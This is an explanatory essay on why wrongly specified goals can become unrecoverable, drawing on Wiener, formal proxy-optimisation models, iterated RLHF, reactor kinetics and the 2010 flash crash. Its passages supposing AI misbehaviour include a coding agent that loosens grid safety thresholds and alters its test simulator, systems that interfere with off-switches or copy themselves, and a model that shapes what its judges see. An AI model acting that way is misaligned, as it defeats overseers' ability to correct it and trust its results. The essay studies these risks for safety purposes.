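# Irreversibility, replication and speed: what makes a wrongly specified goal unrecoverable

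## A wrong goal and how it gets corrected

Goal misspecification occurs when the goal a designer gives a system differs from what the designer wants. The system can be a thermostat, a factory schedule, a trading program or an AI model. Such mismatches are common, and most do little damage because somebody sees the bad result, changes the goal and cleans up. A few could do harm that nobody can stop in time or put right afterwards. Whether a mismatch does such harm depends on how wrong the goal is and on whether people can still correct it once the system is running. Norbert Wiener (1960) made this second factor the centre of an early warning about automatic machines, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. His argument is still a good place to start, but it needs some definitions first.

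### Wrong goals, faults and misuse

A narrow goal is defined by one or a few measurable quantities. A family wants a comfortable house, but no instrument measures comfort, so the heating engineer gives the boiler a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for the intended one. In this case, the proxy is to keep the air around the hallway thermostat at 20 °C. If the thermostat hangs next to the hall radiator, the hall warms up quickly, the boiler cuts out, and a child's bedroom at the far end of the house stays at 15 °C all night. Every part is working, but the engineer gave the boiler the wrong goal.

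Other failures can also leave the bedroom cold. If the thermostat's switch sticks open and the boiler never fires, that is a malfunction. The goal may be fine, but the system fails to do what its designer told it to do. If the boiler is too small for the house, that is a design fault, because the engineer chose a sensible goal but inadequate means. If a landlord turns the dial down to 12 °C to drive out his tenants, that is misuse, because the system does what he wants and he intends the harm.

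The distinction matters because each failure shows up differently. An inspector can find a malfunction by comparing the system's behaviour with its specification. A misspecified system passes that inspection because the error is in the specification, so somebody has to compare the results with what people wanted, which perhaps nobody wrote down. Misuse may be obvious to everyone in the house, but continue because the one person who controls the dial doesn't want to change it. The steps for correcting all three are much the same, so we can learn something about how correction fails from a stuck valve or a crashed program, even where nobody chose a wrong goal.

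### The correction loop

Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* uses the thermostat to illustrate negative feedback, in which a device repeatedly measures how far a result is from a set goal and acts to reduce the difference. This loop keeps the hall at 20 °C, but it can't correct the setting if the house is still uncomfortable, because nothing in the device measures comfort. Correcting the setting takes a second loop that includes people.

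Correction has five steps. The parents *notice* that the child wakes up cold. They *diagnose* the cause, which may take a while because a draughty window or air in the radiator would feel the same, so they check each room with a thermometer. They *decide* whether to raise the setting, which would overheat the hall, or move the thermostat to the bedroom. They *act* through whatever correction channel they have, which is the physical, technical or legal means by which people stop or change a system. Here it is a dial and a screwdriver. Then they *repair* the damage, which might be a patch of mould on the bedroom wall. The response time runs from the first cold night to when the change takes effect, perhaps two or three weeks.

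Nobody in this story specified the goal correctly, and the second attempt may be wrong too. If the bedroom turns out stuffy, the parents try again. A roughly correct goal is good enough when the loop runs often and each pass takes little effort. A simple formal model can make this point exact. Wiener described ordinary human purposes the same way in *God and Golem, Inc*, his book on cybernetics and religion. People usually get what they want by checking intermediate results against their expectations. The feedback "goes through us", so they can turn back before it is too late. He thought catastrophe much more likely when designers build the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He wrote that he would not care to ride on the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take over.

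### Three grades of error

The severity of an error depends on how much of the loop still works. A correctable error, such as the cold bedroom, is one that people can stop and whose damage they can repair without taking on more than they can bear. With a containable error, people can stop further harm, but the harm already done remains. If a pipe in the cold end of the house freezes and bursts over a box of family letters, the parents can shut off the water, but the letters are gone. An unrecoverable error is one whose harm people can neither stop in time nor repair without the affected party taking on more than it can bear.

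The last definition has two variables, the party and the cost, and "unrecoverable" means little until someone specifies both. A burst pipe that an insurer settles as a routine claim could cost an uninsured family its house. "In time" also depends on the party, because it means before the damage exceeds what that party can survive. W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", one of Wiener's own illustrations, shows how much the party matters. A father wishes on a magic talisman for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. The payment settles the matter for the company, but no sum could settle it for the parents.

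When an error ruins someone, a larger party can usually absorb the loss, as a bank does when a firm goes bankrupt or a state does when a town floods. So society as a whole can survive many errors that are unrecoverable for one of its members. If an error ruined humanity, there would be no larger party to absorb the loss.

### Wiener's argument

Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, he argued against the comfortable, common belief that people can always step in and change what a machine does, because they build machines and nothing comes out of a machine that they did not put in. The journal *Science* printed the lecture the following May.

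Wiener was willing to grant that people can eventually understand anything a machine does, but he worried that they would understand it too late. Machines work much faster than people on the tasks they can do, so a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did it, and criticism is useless by then. Similarly, a driver is formally in control of a car, but the car may hit a wall before the driver can see the wall and brake. Human slowness can therefore nullify human control even when nobody has given it up. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines must keep pace with the machines' performance if they are to avoid disaster.

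Wiener's evidence was a checkers program that the computer scientist Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. The program kept a record of past games and adjusted how much weight it gave to such things as mobility and captured pieces. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat Samuel. Wiener took it as proof that such machines escape their makers' fully effective control. He added that automatic programming leaves the designer with no working understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. The example is weaker than he made it sound, because a loss of understanding becomes dangerous only when the machine is connected to something that matters. Samuel may have lost track of his program's tactics, but its moves affected only the game, and he could always start another.

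The next part of the paper's argument, and its most original, concerns information. Wiener argued that human action is feedback action, so people need to know when to change the machine's course as well as have a way to change it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles and motor nerves may be sound but the patient no longer senses the body's position. Such a patient cannot stand up, and the condition is as disabling as paralysis. Similarly, the operators of a fast machine may have a working off switch but not know until too late when to press it.

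In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water while his master is away, and it has nearly drowned him by the time the master returns. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. In another story, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

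Wiener told these stories as two versions of one danger, but they go wrong for different reasons. The apprentice is standing in the water and knows what the problem is, but he has no correction channel, and finding one would take longer than he has. The factory owner has a correction channel, since he could shut the plant on any day of those six months, but he doesn't know that he should. The factory isn't especially fast, and six months is plenty of time for a person to act. The owner is ruined because news of the glut travels more slowly than the bottles pile up. This fits Wiener's remark near the end of the paper that two controllers working on very different time scales run into trouble whichever of them is slower.

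He concluded that if people use a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that the data for intervening arrive only after the action is complete, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. His gravest example was the use of learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Designers could not train such a machine on real wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably leave nobody alive, so they would have to train it on war games. If the rules of the game scored victory without counting the country's survival, the machine might well win with a strategy that destroyed the country.

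The conclusion is conditional, so it does not show that any machine of 1960 was beyond interference. Designers could still avoid the danger by getting the purpose exactly right at the start or by keeping the ability to intervene. Wiener later gave reasons to doubt that they could often get the purpose right at the start. They would have to foresee every step of the process, whereas people normally look a little way ahead and then look again. Fail-safe devices make a breakdown take a harmless form, such as a failing pump emptying itself of water so that it does not explode, but they help only against dangers that somebody has already recognised. If that is right, most of the safety in practice has to come from keeping the ability to intervene.

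### Samuel's reply

Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, except when it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to show are ones its programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer also specified.

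This is a good answer to one of Wiener's worries. Wiener had compared machines to clever slaves who end up controlling their masters, and had cited the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would come to dominate mankind. Arthur Samuel pointed out that a checkers program, unlike a slave, has no wishes of its own.

This does not refute the rest of the argument. The bottle factory has no will either. It makes bottles because its owner told it to, and his ruin fits Samuel's principle that what comes out is what was put in. Wiener used genies and talismans as examples because magic in such stories grants a wish as worded, whatever the wisher meant. Samuel also concedes more than he seems to have thought when he refers to "subsidiary" intentions. A programmer can write every rule and still be unable to foresee what follows from them, as Samuel's own program showed each time it beat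 him. Alan Turing had made a similar point ten years earlier, against Ada Lovelace's caution about exaggerating the powers of Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* recounts Turing's suggestion that people could order a computer to be original by programming it to give answers they cannot predict.

Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two decades later Samuel (1981), commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers, described the later Wiener's concern with automation as almost paranoid, and his fears as largely unjustified given how much good computers had done. But that good was evidence about the computers of those years, most of which did work that people could check and do again. Wiener was warning about machines whose work people could not check and do again.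 In the same comments Samuel endorsed a line from the earlier paper, that the danger in machines is only "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". A badly chosen goal that a machine faithfully carries out fits that description. The two men were therefore closer on the source of the danger than their tone suggests, and their real disagreement was about whether people would catch their mistakes in time.

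### Five conditions that could break the loop

Wiener's sentence about fast and irrevocable action combines speed, missing information and irreversibility, which can occur separately. Self-replication and interference with correction may also make a wrong goal unrecoverable. Each of these five conditions breaks the correction loop at a different point.

- **Speed** leaves people no time to decide and act before the harm is complete.
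- **Opacity**, the difficulty of telling from outside what a system is doing or why, blocks noticing and diagnosis, as it did for the factory owner.
- **Irreversible effects** defeat repair, however promptly people carry out the other four steps.
- **Self-replication**, the danger at the centre of the computer scientist Bill Joy's well-known essay of 2000, undermines the step of acting, because stopping one copy does nothing to the others.
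- **Interference with the means of correction** also strikes at acting, by disabling the switch, the access or the legal authority through which people would have acted.

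## A model of why regular correction makes a wrong goal tolerable

A family can live with a roughly correct thermostat setting because somebody notices when the result is bad and changes the setting. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled this idea mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a human knows what she wants but can't change the world herself, and a robot can change the world but pursues only the goal she gives it. They prove that a goal that omits something she cares about can eventually leave her arbitrarily badly off if she never revises it, but that the same sort of goal can serve her well if she revises it often enough. The second proof needs several assumptions, and each of the five conditions removes at least one of them.

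### Attributes, a budget and an incomplete proxy

The model describes the world by L numbers, called attributes. Each attribute measures something the human values, and her utility goes up whenever any of them goes up. A resource constraint limits the attributes jointly, so past some point raising one means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

The robot's proxy objective counts only J of the L attributes. The human leaves out the rest because there are too many to list or they are too hard to measure. The robot changes the world in small steps to reach the highest proxy score it can. It gets no credit for the omitted attributes, so it uses up whatever resources they hold.

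Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four values. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

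Suppose the platform starts with revenue and engagement at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6.78 each, which uses the whole budget. These starting values and the speeds below are only illustrative. The system raises revenue and engagement at the same rate, and diversity and well-being fall equally to stay within the budget.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | Utility | Time at 0.1 a day | Time at 10 a day |
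|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 6.78 | 4.0 | 17.6 | start | start |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 30 days | 7.2 hours |
| 6.78 | 2.00 | 13.6 | 17.6 | 48 days | 11.5 hours |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 51 days | 12.2 hours |

At first, pursuing the incomplete goal raises utility. Because the constraint uses squares, the higher an attribute already is, the more the others must fall to raise it further. Diversity initially falls by only about 0.3 units per unit of revenue gained. When all four attributes stand at 5, the exchange is one for one, and utility reaches 20, the highest total the constraint allows. By the time revenue reaches 6.78, diversity is falling at a rate of 3.4 units per unit of revenue. The proxy score rises throughout, so anyone who watched only the proxy would see 51 days of steady improvement.

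If revenue and engagement each grow by 0.1 a day, the human has 48 days before utility falls below where it started. At 10 a day, she has 11.5 hours. The decline also speeds up. At 0.1 a day, utility takes about 18 days to fall from 20 back to its starting value of 17.6, then loses another 3.4 points in three days. If she waits until users are worse off than they were at the start, she has only those three days left, or 42 minutes at 10 a day.

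### What happens if nobody changes the proxy

Theorem 2 of the paper generalises the downward half of this curve. For any level of utility, however low, a robot that fully optimises the proxy will end at or below that level if the floor of even one omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every proxy that omits at least one attribute and increases with each attribute it includes, whatever method the robot uses to optimise.

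The main condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states that reach that level must be compact. Loosely, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. The condition typically holds when each further increase in an attribute adds less utility or takes more resources. It is necessary as well as sufficient. Where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete proxy that the robot can push to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

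In the recommendation example, the loss stops at 14.1 because negative numbers have positive squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use up budget and gain the system nothing. Under a different constraint, the loss can keep growing. Take two attributes, a and b, that both start at zero, with utility a + b and the constraint eᵃ + eᵇ ≤ 2. If the proxy counts only a, it can never rise above 0.7, but the robot will keep cutting b for ever smaller gains in a. Moving b from −5 to −10 adds less than 0.004 to the proxy and lowers utility by about 5.

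So how bad "arbitrarily low" is depends on the floor. A platform that neglects diversity probably has a floor its owners can tolerate. If the omitted attribute is something like a breathable atmosphere, the floor is much lower.

### What regular checks can guarantee

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the human intervene at fixed intervals. At each check she sees everything that has happened so far and either keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off.

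This alone guarantees almost nothing. If she plans for the worst robot that fits the description, her best choice is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing (Proposition 3). Such a robot could increase its proxy score by raising revenue slightly while destroying an enormous amount of diversity. Some possible robot would do more harm than good between checks, however short the interval.

They therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to spend the freed resources on the proxy. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. In the recommendation example, sensitivity starts at 0.25 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being.

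Theorem 3 states that if the human builds the proxy from the J most sensitive attributes, then within some neighbourhood of the current state, every gain in the efficient robot's proxy score is also a gain in her utility. By Proposition 4, utility goes up between every check and the next if the robot's speed multiplied by the interval between checks is less than the distance to the edge of the neighbourhood. She can repeat this, choosing a new proxy each time, until the most sensitive attributes left to choose between are all equally sensitive.

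Revenue and engagement are therefore the right proxy from the first day until day 30, when all four sensitivities equal 0.1 and the human should switch the system off. At the slower speed, a weekly check is enough. On day 28 she would find the four values nearly level, and letting the system run for another week would lose only about a tenth of a point. At the faster speed, the proxy is just as incomplete, but she would need to check every hundred minutes, day and night, to have the same margin.

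The paper also considers a robot that must leave the omitted attributes unchanged. This prevents the harm, but in the recommendation example it also prevents any benefit, because the platform has no budget left to increase revenue. The robot must also protect a long list of things that nobody has written down, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

### Where the five conditions enter

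Speed breaks the limit in Proposition 4 directly, as the hundredfold acceleration did.

Opacity stops the human from seeing the state of the world. In the model, she sees every attribute at every check, including the community well-being that the designers omitted because it was so hard to measure. This is the model's most awkward assumption, since a designer who could see well-being clearly could perhaps have put it in the proxy. The best defence is that people can often recognise trouble they can't express as a formula. For example, a manager who reads the complaints may know that users are miserable long before she has a metric for it. But this defence fails when nobody notices the damage by looking.

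Irreversible effects matter because real operators miss checks and then need to be able to undo the damage. In the example, diversity and well-being are at zero on day 51, but the human could restore them by giving the system a new proxy made of those two. Proposition 4 doesn't rely on this option, because under its assumptions every step is an improvement and there is nothing to undo. Research on learning with trap states studies what happens when operators can't go back.

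Self-replication means we can no longer assume that there is one robot to switch off or that its speed has a limit. If the recommendation program doubled every day and each copy pushed at 0.1 a day, the 48 days would shrink to under six.

The model assumes that the robot stops the moment the human sends "off". This assumption fails if the robot interferes with her signal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that their solution depends on the robot not hindering her, and refer to the off-switch game, a separate model of when a robot would let a person switch it off.

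### What the model leaves out

The model uses an idealized human who has settled preferences, knows them exactly and never misjudges a sensitivity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertain preferences, limited rationality and disagreement between people to future work.

She also needs to know how long she can wait, and Theorem 3 proves only that a safe neighbourhood exists. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation of a proxy turns harmful. Finding it would take a mathematical description of the gap between the proxy and what the developer intended, which developers of general-purpose AI don't have. The paper concludes that they need a principled limit on how far they optimise such systems. In the recommendation example, the turning point was easy to find only because both formulas were known.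 The objection is less serious for a human who checks often, since she needs to know only which attributes matter most right now. But she still has to guess how often to check, and with a fast robot a wrong guess could do serious harm.

The robot is also much simpler than an advanced AI system would be. It reacts to its current proxy and never anticipates the next check. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, list features that a formal model would need before it could inform the debate about whether AI might cause human extinction. In such a model, the things people value can't be basic components of the world, as the attributes are here. The system must also have some way to get round its restraints, such as copying itself or tampering with controls that are part of the world it acts on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot can't copy itself or tamper with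 its controls. Their theorems are therefore good evidence about what correction needs in order to work, but very little evidence about how often real AI systems will meet those needs.

### Why a safe fixed objective would need so much information

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much a designer would have to write into a goal at the start to avoid all this checking. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score an agent only on the outcomes of its actions. The designer sets the objective once, and the agent then learns how its environment works and picks the course of action that scores best.

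Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best average performance of a policy that contains no information about the environment or what the designer wants. They compare it to running an untrained neural network, which is useless but mostly harmless. The *primordial value* is what the designer gets when a highly capable agent optimises a goal that contains no information about what she wants. They assume that this is much worse. Performance is catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold between the two baselines, which means that the designer would have been better off with an agent that knew nothing. This definition doesn't mention repair, so a catastrophe in their sense need not be an unrecoverable error.

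They then prove a lower bound on the information that the objective must carry about the designer's wishes if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might be in. D measures how far the safety threshold v lies above a low baseline b, which is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The formula is D = v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b)).

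D grows with the number of bits it takes to pick out one acceptable outcome. The factor 1/p arises because the designer writes the goal before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable. If the first outcome she names is not, the agent needs a second choice, then a third, so she has to list enough outcomes that at least one will probably be attainable.

The size of the bound depends heavily on the inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.001 and an attainability of one in a billion, it is about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A designer who taught the agent by choosing between pairs of outcomes would have to make at least four billion choices, since each choice supplies at most one bit. Marklund and colleagues give a much larger example, a coding agent whose outcomes are complete records of everything it will ever observe. They suggest that specifying one such record might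 take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of them.

The proof also assumes that learning which outcomes are possible gives no information about which are good, and that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. The second assumption is plainly false of human preferences, as the paper acknowledges. A second theorem therefore groups similar outcomes and lets the agent generalise perfectly within each group. The paper argues that the bound can stay as large, but this argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If people mostly judge outcomes by broad features, such as whether the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt, a group could be so broad that the agent can nearly always reach it, and 1/p would be close to one. I don't think the paper rules this out, so its claim that a safe fixed objective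 needs a prohibitive amount of information is plausible for very complex preferences but unproven for ours.

### Why the harm comes from competence

In this model, an agent that knows nothing is safe. For example, a humanoid robot running an untrained network falls over and lies there. But a superintelligent robot given an arbitrary goal would do everything it could to reach states that score well by that goal, and those states might look nothing like the world people live in.

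The same contrast appears in a more ordinary case, a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent that acts at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. Now suppose a very capable agent is scored on having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Engineers could patch the objective against either trick after seeing it, but they couldn't list every such trick beforehand.

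A moderately competent agent can still be useful with a wrong goal. Marklund et al. prove that, under a mild condition, even an objective carrying very little information can beat the contemporary value if the designer limits how hard the agent optimises it. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The recommendation system followed this pattern. It did good for 30 days and would have been a success if somebody had stopped it then. The theorem shows that a suitable limit exists, but the designer still has to find it.

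### How far "fixed" carries the result

The designer needs a long list of acceptable outcomes only because she must finish writing it before anyone knows what is possible. If she could answer questions later, she would have to judge only the outcomes actually available, which should remove much of the burden. The paper recommends continual updating to reduce the burden, and leaves open when updating would prevent catastrophe. Its theorem is therefore not evidence that regular correction fails. But updating requires that she can either judge an outcome before it happens or survive it and learn from it.

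Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested updating on small language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is thus a proxy objective. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi repeated this cycle four times, collecting new comparisons each time. They used a larger reward model in place of human judges, which let them measure how far the proxy had drifted from the "true" preferences.

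After one round, heavy optimisation drove the true score below zero. Repeatedly updating the reward model kept the score positive, even when the language model had moved just as far from its starting point. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The most robust method kept all the old comparisons and restarted the language model from its original state each round. When training instead continued from the latest version, a model that had over-optimised in the second round failed to recover, because retraining the reward model didn't undo the effects of the old one. People can't reset a power grid or an ecosystem to an earlier state as easily as they can a small model. The simulated judge was also consistent and always available, unlike human judges.

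Updates can introduce errors of their own. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how a proxy learned from human choices can go badly wrong when it rewards a step towards a goal as well as the goal itself. Suppose that an agent gains 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 1 for each turn on the step before it, and must wait about 100 turns after each success to try again. Repeatedly reaching the goal earns roughly 1 point per turn. If the proxy mistakenly gives the preceding step a value of 5, the agent scores higher on the proxy by staying on that step forever, while actually losing 1 point per turn. The paper gives the example of an AI therapist that keeps a patient practising short abstentions from a compulsion and never moves on to the longer ones that would cure him. The provider would presumably fix this on seeing it, but might then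 find the therapist stuck on another intermediate step. Repeated fixes like these are tolerable as long as each failure is visible and does little harm.

The word "fixed" is also a problem because, as Kovarik and colleagues point out, the process of updating can become a target of optimisation. A system trained continually on human feedback can be understood as maximising long-run human approval, an objective that stays the same however often people revise their ratings. In Wolf's experiments, each round of training optimised only the current reward model, so the language model gained nothing by influencing the next round. A system that planned across rounds could gain by shaping what its judges saw, so frequent updates would be much weaker evidence that people were still correcting its goal.

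## Speed: harm that outruns the response

A correction comes in time if the first four steps of the loop take less time than the harm takes to pass the limit that the affected party can bear:

time to notice + diagnose + decide + act < time until harm passes the limit

The left side is the response time. It excludes repair, which people can do afterwards, if at all. The four terms add up, so the total is at least as long as the slowest step. The right side depends on how fast the harm grows, which may have little to do with how fast the machine runs. A processor can do billions of additions a second to fill in a spreadsheet, and its user still has all afternoon to spot a mistake. Wiener's bottle factory ran at an ordinary industrial pace but ruined its owner before he noticed.

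### Why exponential growth is different

Suppose a pipe leaks 10 litres an hour into a cellar, and the family can tolerate 1,000 litres. If they notice after an hour, they have 99 hours left to stop the leak. If they could tolerate ten times as much water, they would have about ten times as long.

Now suppose the crack keeps widening, so that the amount of water doubles every hour. If the family notices at 10 litres, they have 6.6 hours left. A cellar ten times as large would give them only 3.3 more hours. Stopping this leak an hour late leaves them another 1,000 litres to mop up, compared with 10 for the steady leak.

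In general, if harm starts at h₀ and grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) in every period T, it reaches a limit H after T × ln(H/h₀). Because of the logarithm, catching the harm when it is smaller, or being able to bear more of it, adds little time. Slowing the growth helps much more, since doubling T doubles the time available. People are also likely to overestimate how long they have. Three hours before the limit, the widening leak has put only 125 litres in the cellar, and a family that judges by the size of the puddle will think it has days.

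Anything that copies itself can grow like this, including computer worms such as Slammer, which spread in 2003. A process in which each step triggers a slightly larger one can also grow like this, like the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

### How a reactor gives its operators time

In a reactor, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases two or three more neutrons. Most of these escape or are absorbed by other materials. When the reactor runs steadily, exactly one neutron from each fission causes another fission. Engineers measure any departure from this balance as *reactivity*. At a reactivity of 0.001, each generation of neutrons is about 0.1% larger than the one before.

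A nuclear chain reaction can grow quickly because its neutron generations are very short. In *Overview of Nuclear Reactor Physics and Kinetics*, a training lecture from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, Nio (2025) calculates that if every neutron appeared at the moment of fission, a generation would last about 0.0001 seconds. The reactor's period, the time its power takes to grow about 2.7-fold, would be 0.1 seconds. If nothing else slowed the reaction, power would grow about 22,000-fold in one second, from 1 megawatt to 22,000 megawatts. The figure depends heavily on the assumed neutron lifetime. With a lifetime of 0.00021 seconds, the course notes in BYU's *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV* (2018) give a 117-fold increase, which is still too fast for an operator to control.

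Real reactors are much slower because about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 arrive late. They come from fission products that have to decay first, such as bromine-87, which lasts about 80 seconds on average. The delay averages about 13 seconds across all these fission products, which is enough to raise the average time between generations to about 0.085 seconds, roughly 850 times what it would be without the late neutrons.

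With the delayed neutrons included, Nio's equations give a quick jump in power of about 18%, then a period of about 70 seconds. Power takes about 37 seconds to reach double its starting level. The US Department of Energy handbook *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) attributes operators' control over the rate of change to these neutrons. They slow the process enough for the operators and the control rods to act, though they don't make the operators any quicker.

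This margin shrinks as reactivity rises. The periods below are only rough because they come from the same equations, which treat all the late neutrons as having one average delay.

| Reactivity | Period |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70 seconds |
| 0.003 | 15 seconds |
| 0.005 | 4 seconds |
| 0.0065 | 0.5 seconds |
| 0.0075 | 0.1 seconds |

At 0.0065, reactivity equals the fraction of neutrons that arrive late. Below that value, the chain reaction can't grow without the late neutrons, so their delay slows its growth. At that value, the prompt neutrons, those released at the moment of fission, can sustain the reaction alone, and engineers call the reactor *prompt critical*. Above it, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons. The term is a convenient marker for the change from a slow time scale to a fast one, though according to DOE, neutrons don't suddenly behave differently at this point. As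 the table shows, most of the operators' time has gone before the reactor gets there. A prompt-critical surge caused the Chernobyl core to explode, according to the training text *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004).

A prompt-critical reactor isn't always a disaster, though. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, notes in its training material that operators of TRIGA research reactors deliberately make them prompt critical to produce short pulses of power, using specially designed fuel. As the fuel heats up, it reduces the reactivity almost immediately, so the pulse ends by itself before anyone could intervene. A fast process can therefore be safe if something equally fast holds it back.

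### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices already down more than 4% on the day fell another 5–6% in a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) spent months reconstructing the events. Their report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, gives a central role to one large sale.

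At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already held. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

The program did what its users had told it to do, but the goal was wrong. Volume was a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb, and that afternoon it was a bad one. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the early contracts and soon tried to sell them. With few other buyers, they began trading the contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. All of this counted as volume, and the program had been selling faster as volume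 rose. It sold its first 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, which the company had made partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account, the first 75,000 had taken more than five hours.

The price of the E-Mini fell by about 3% in four minutes and then by another 1.7% in 15 seconds. Standing orders to buy shrank to less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and when trading resumed, prices steadied and began to climb. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate on behalf of the exchange's owner, CME Group, said the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second before the pause and rose more than 40 points in the three minutes after it.

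The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, and sold more than half of its contracts after the pause. Its goal was as crude as before, but buyers had returned and prices rose. The harm came from a poor proxy combined with a market with almost no buyers left.

The program's share of the blame is uncertain. Between 2:32 and 2:45 it sold about 35,000 contracts, while all investors of its kind, who trade to build up or reduce a position, sold a net total of more than 80,000. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's detailed trading records, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded that day much as they had on the three days before. Misuse may also have played a part. In 2015 US prosecutors brought 22 criminal counts, including market manipulation, against a trader over that day's events, according to Encyclopedia.pub.

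### Nobody had time to diagnose it

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010), who worked at the SEC, reported that those staff later told the agency's investigators they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error. The firms couldn't trade on erroneous prices, and they weren't sure they wanted to trade even if the prices were real. Many reduced their trading or stopped. Some switched to manual trading but could follow only a few securities because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

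Berman gave the example of Procter & Gamble, whose shares were down 23% one minute and 36% the next. He found it remarkable that no one in the whole market came up with $25 million to buy shares in such a company at a 23% discount. The shares rose by more than 25% over the next five minutes, so anyone who had understood what was happening could have made a lot of money. The investigators needed three months to gather the data on those few minutes of trading.

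With so many buyers gone, some sell orders could be matched only with placeholder quotes, at prices nobody expected to trade at. Some shares sold for a penny, and others for as much as $100,000. By about 3:00 p.m. most prices were back to normal. That evening the exchanges and the brokerage industry's own regulator cancelled over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, because their prices were at least 60% away from the 2:40 values.

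The market as a whole recovered within the hour. But an investor who had sold at 40% below the 2:40 price was inside the threshold and got none of the loss back, so for that investor the error was containable at best.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, easily noticed its problem on 1 August 2012. The cause was a software and deployment fault rather than a wrong goal. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how it happened.

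Knight had installed new code on the system that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until a counter showed that the order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere and never retested the function. The new code reused the flag that had once turned Power Peg on, so when trading opened, customers' orders activated it on the eighth server. Because the counter had been moved, the server kept sending smaller orders after the customers' orders were complete.

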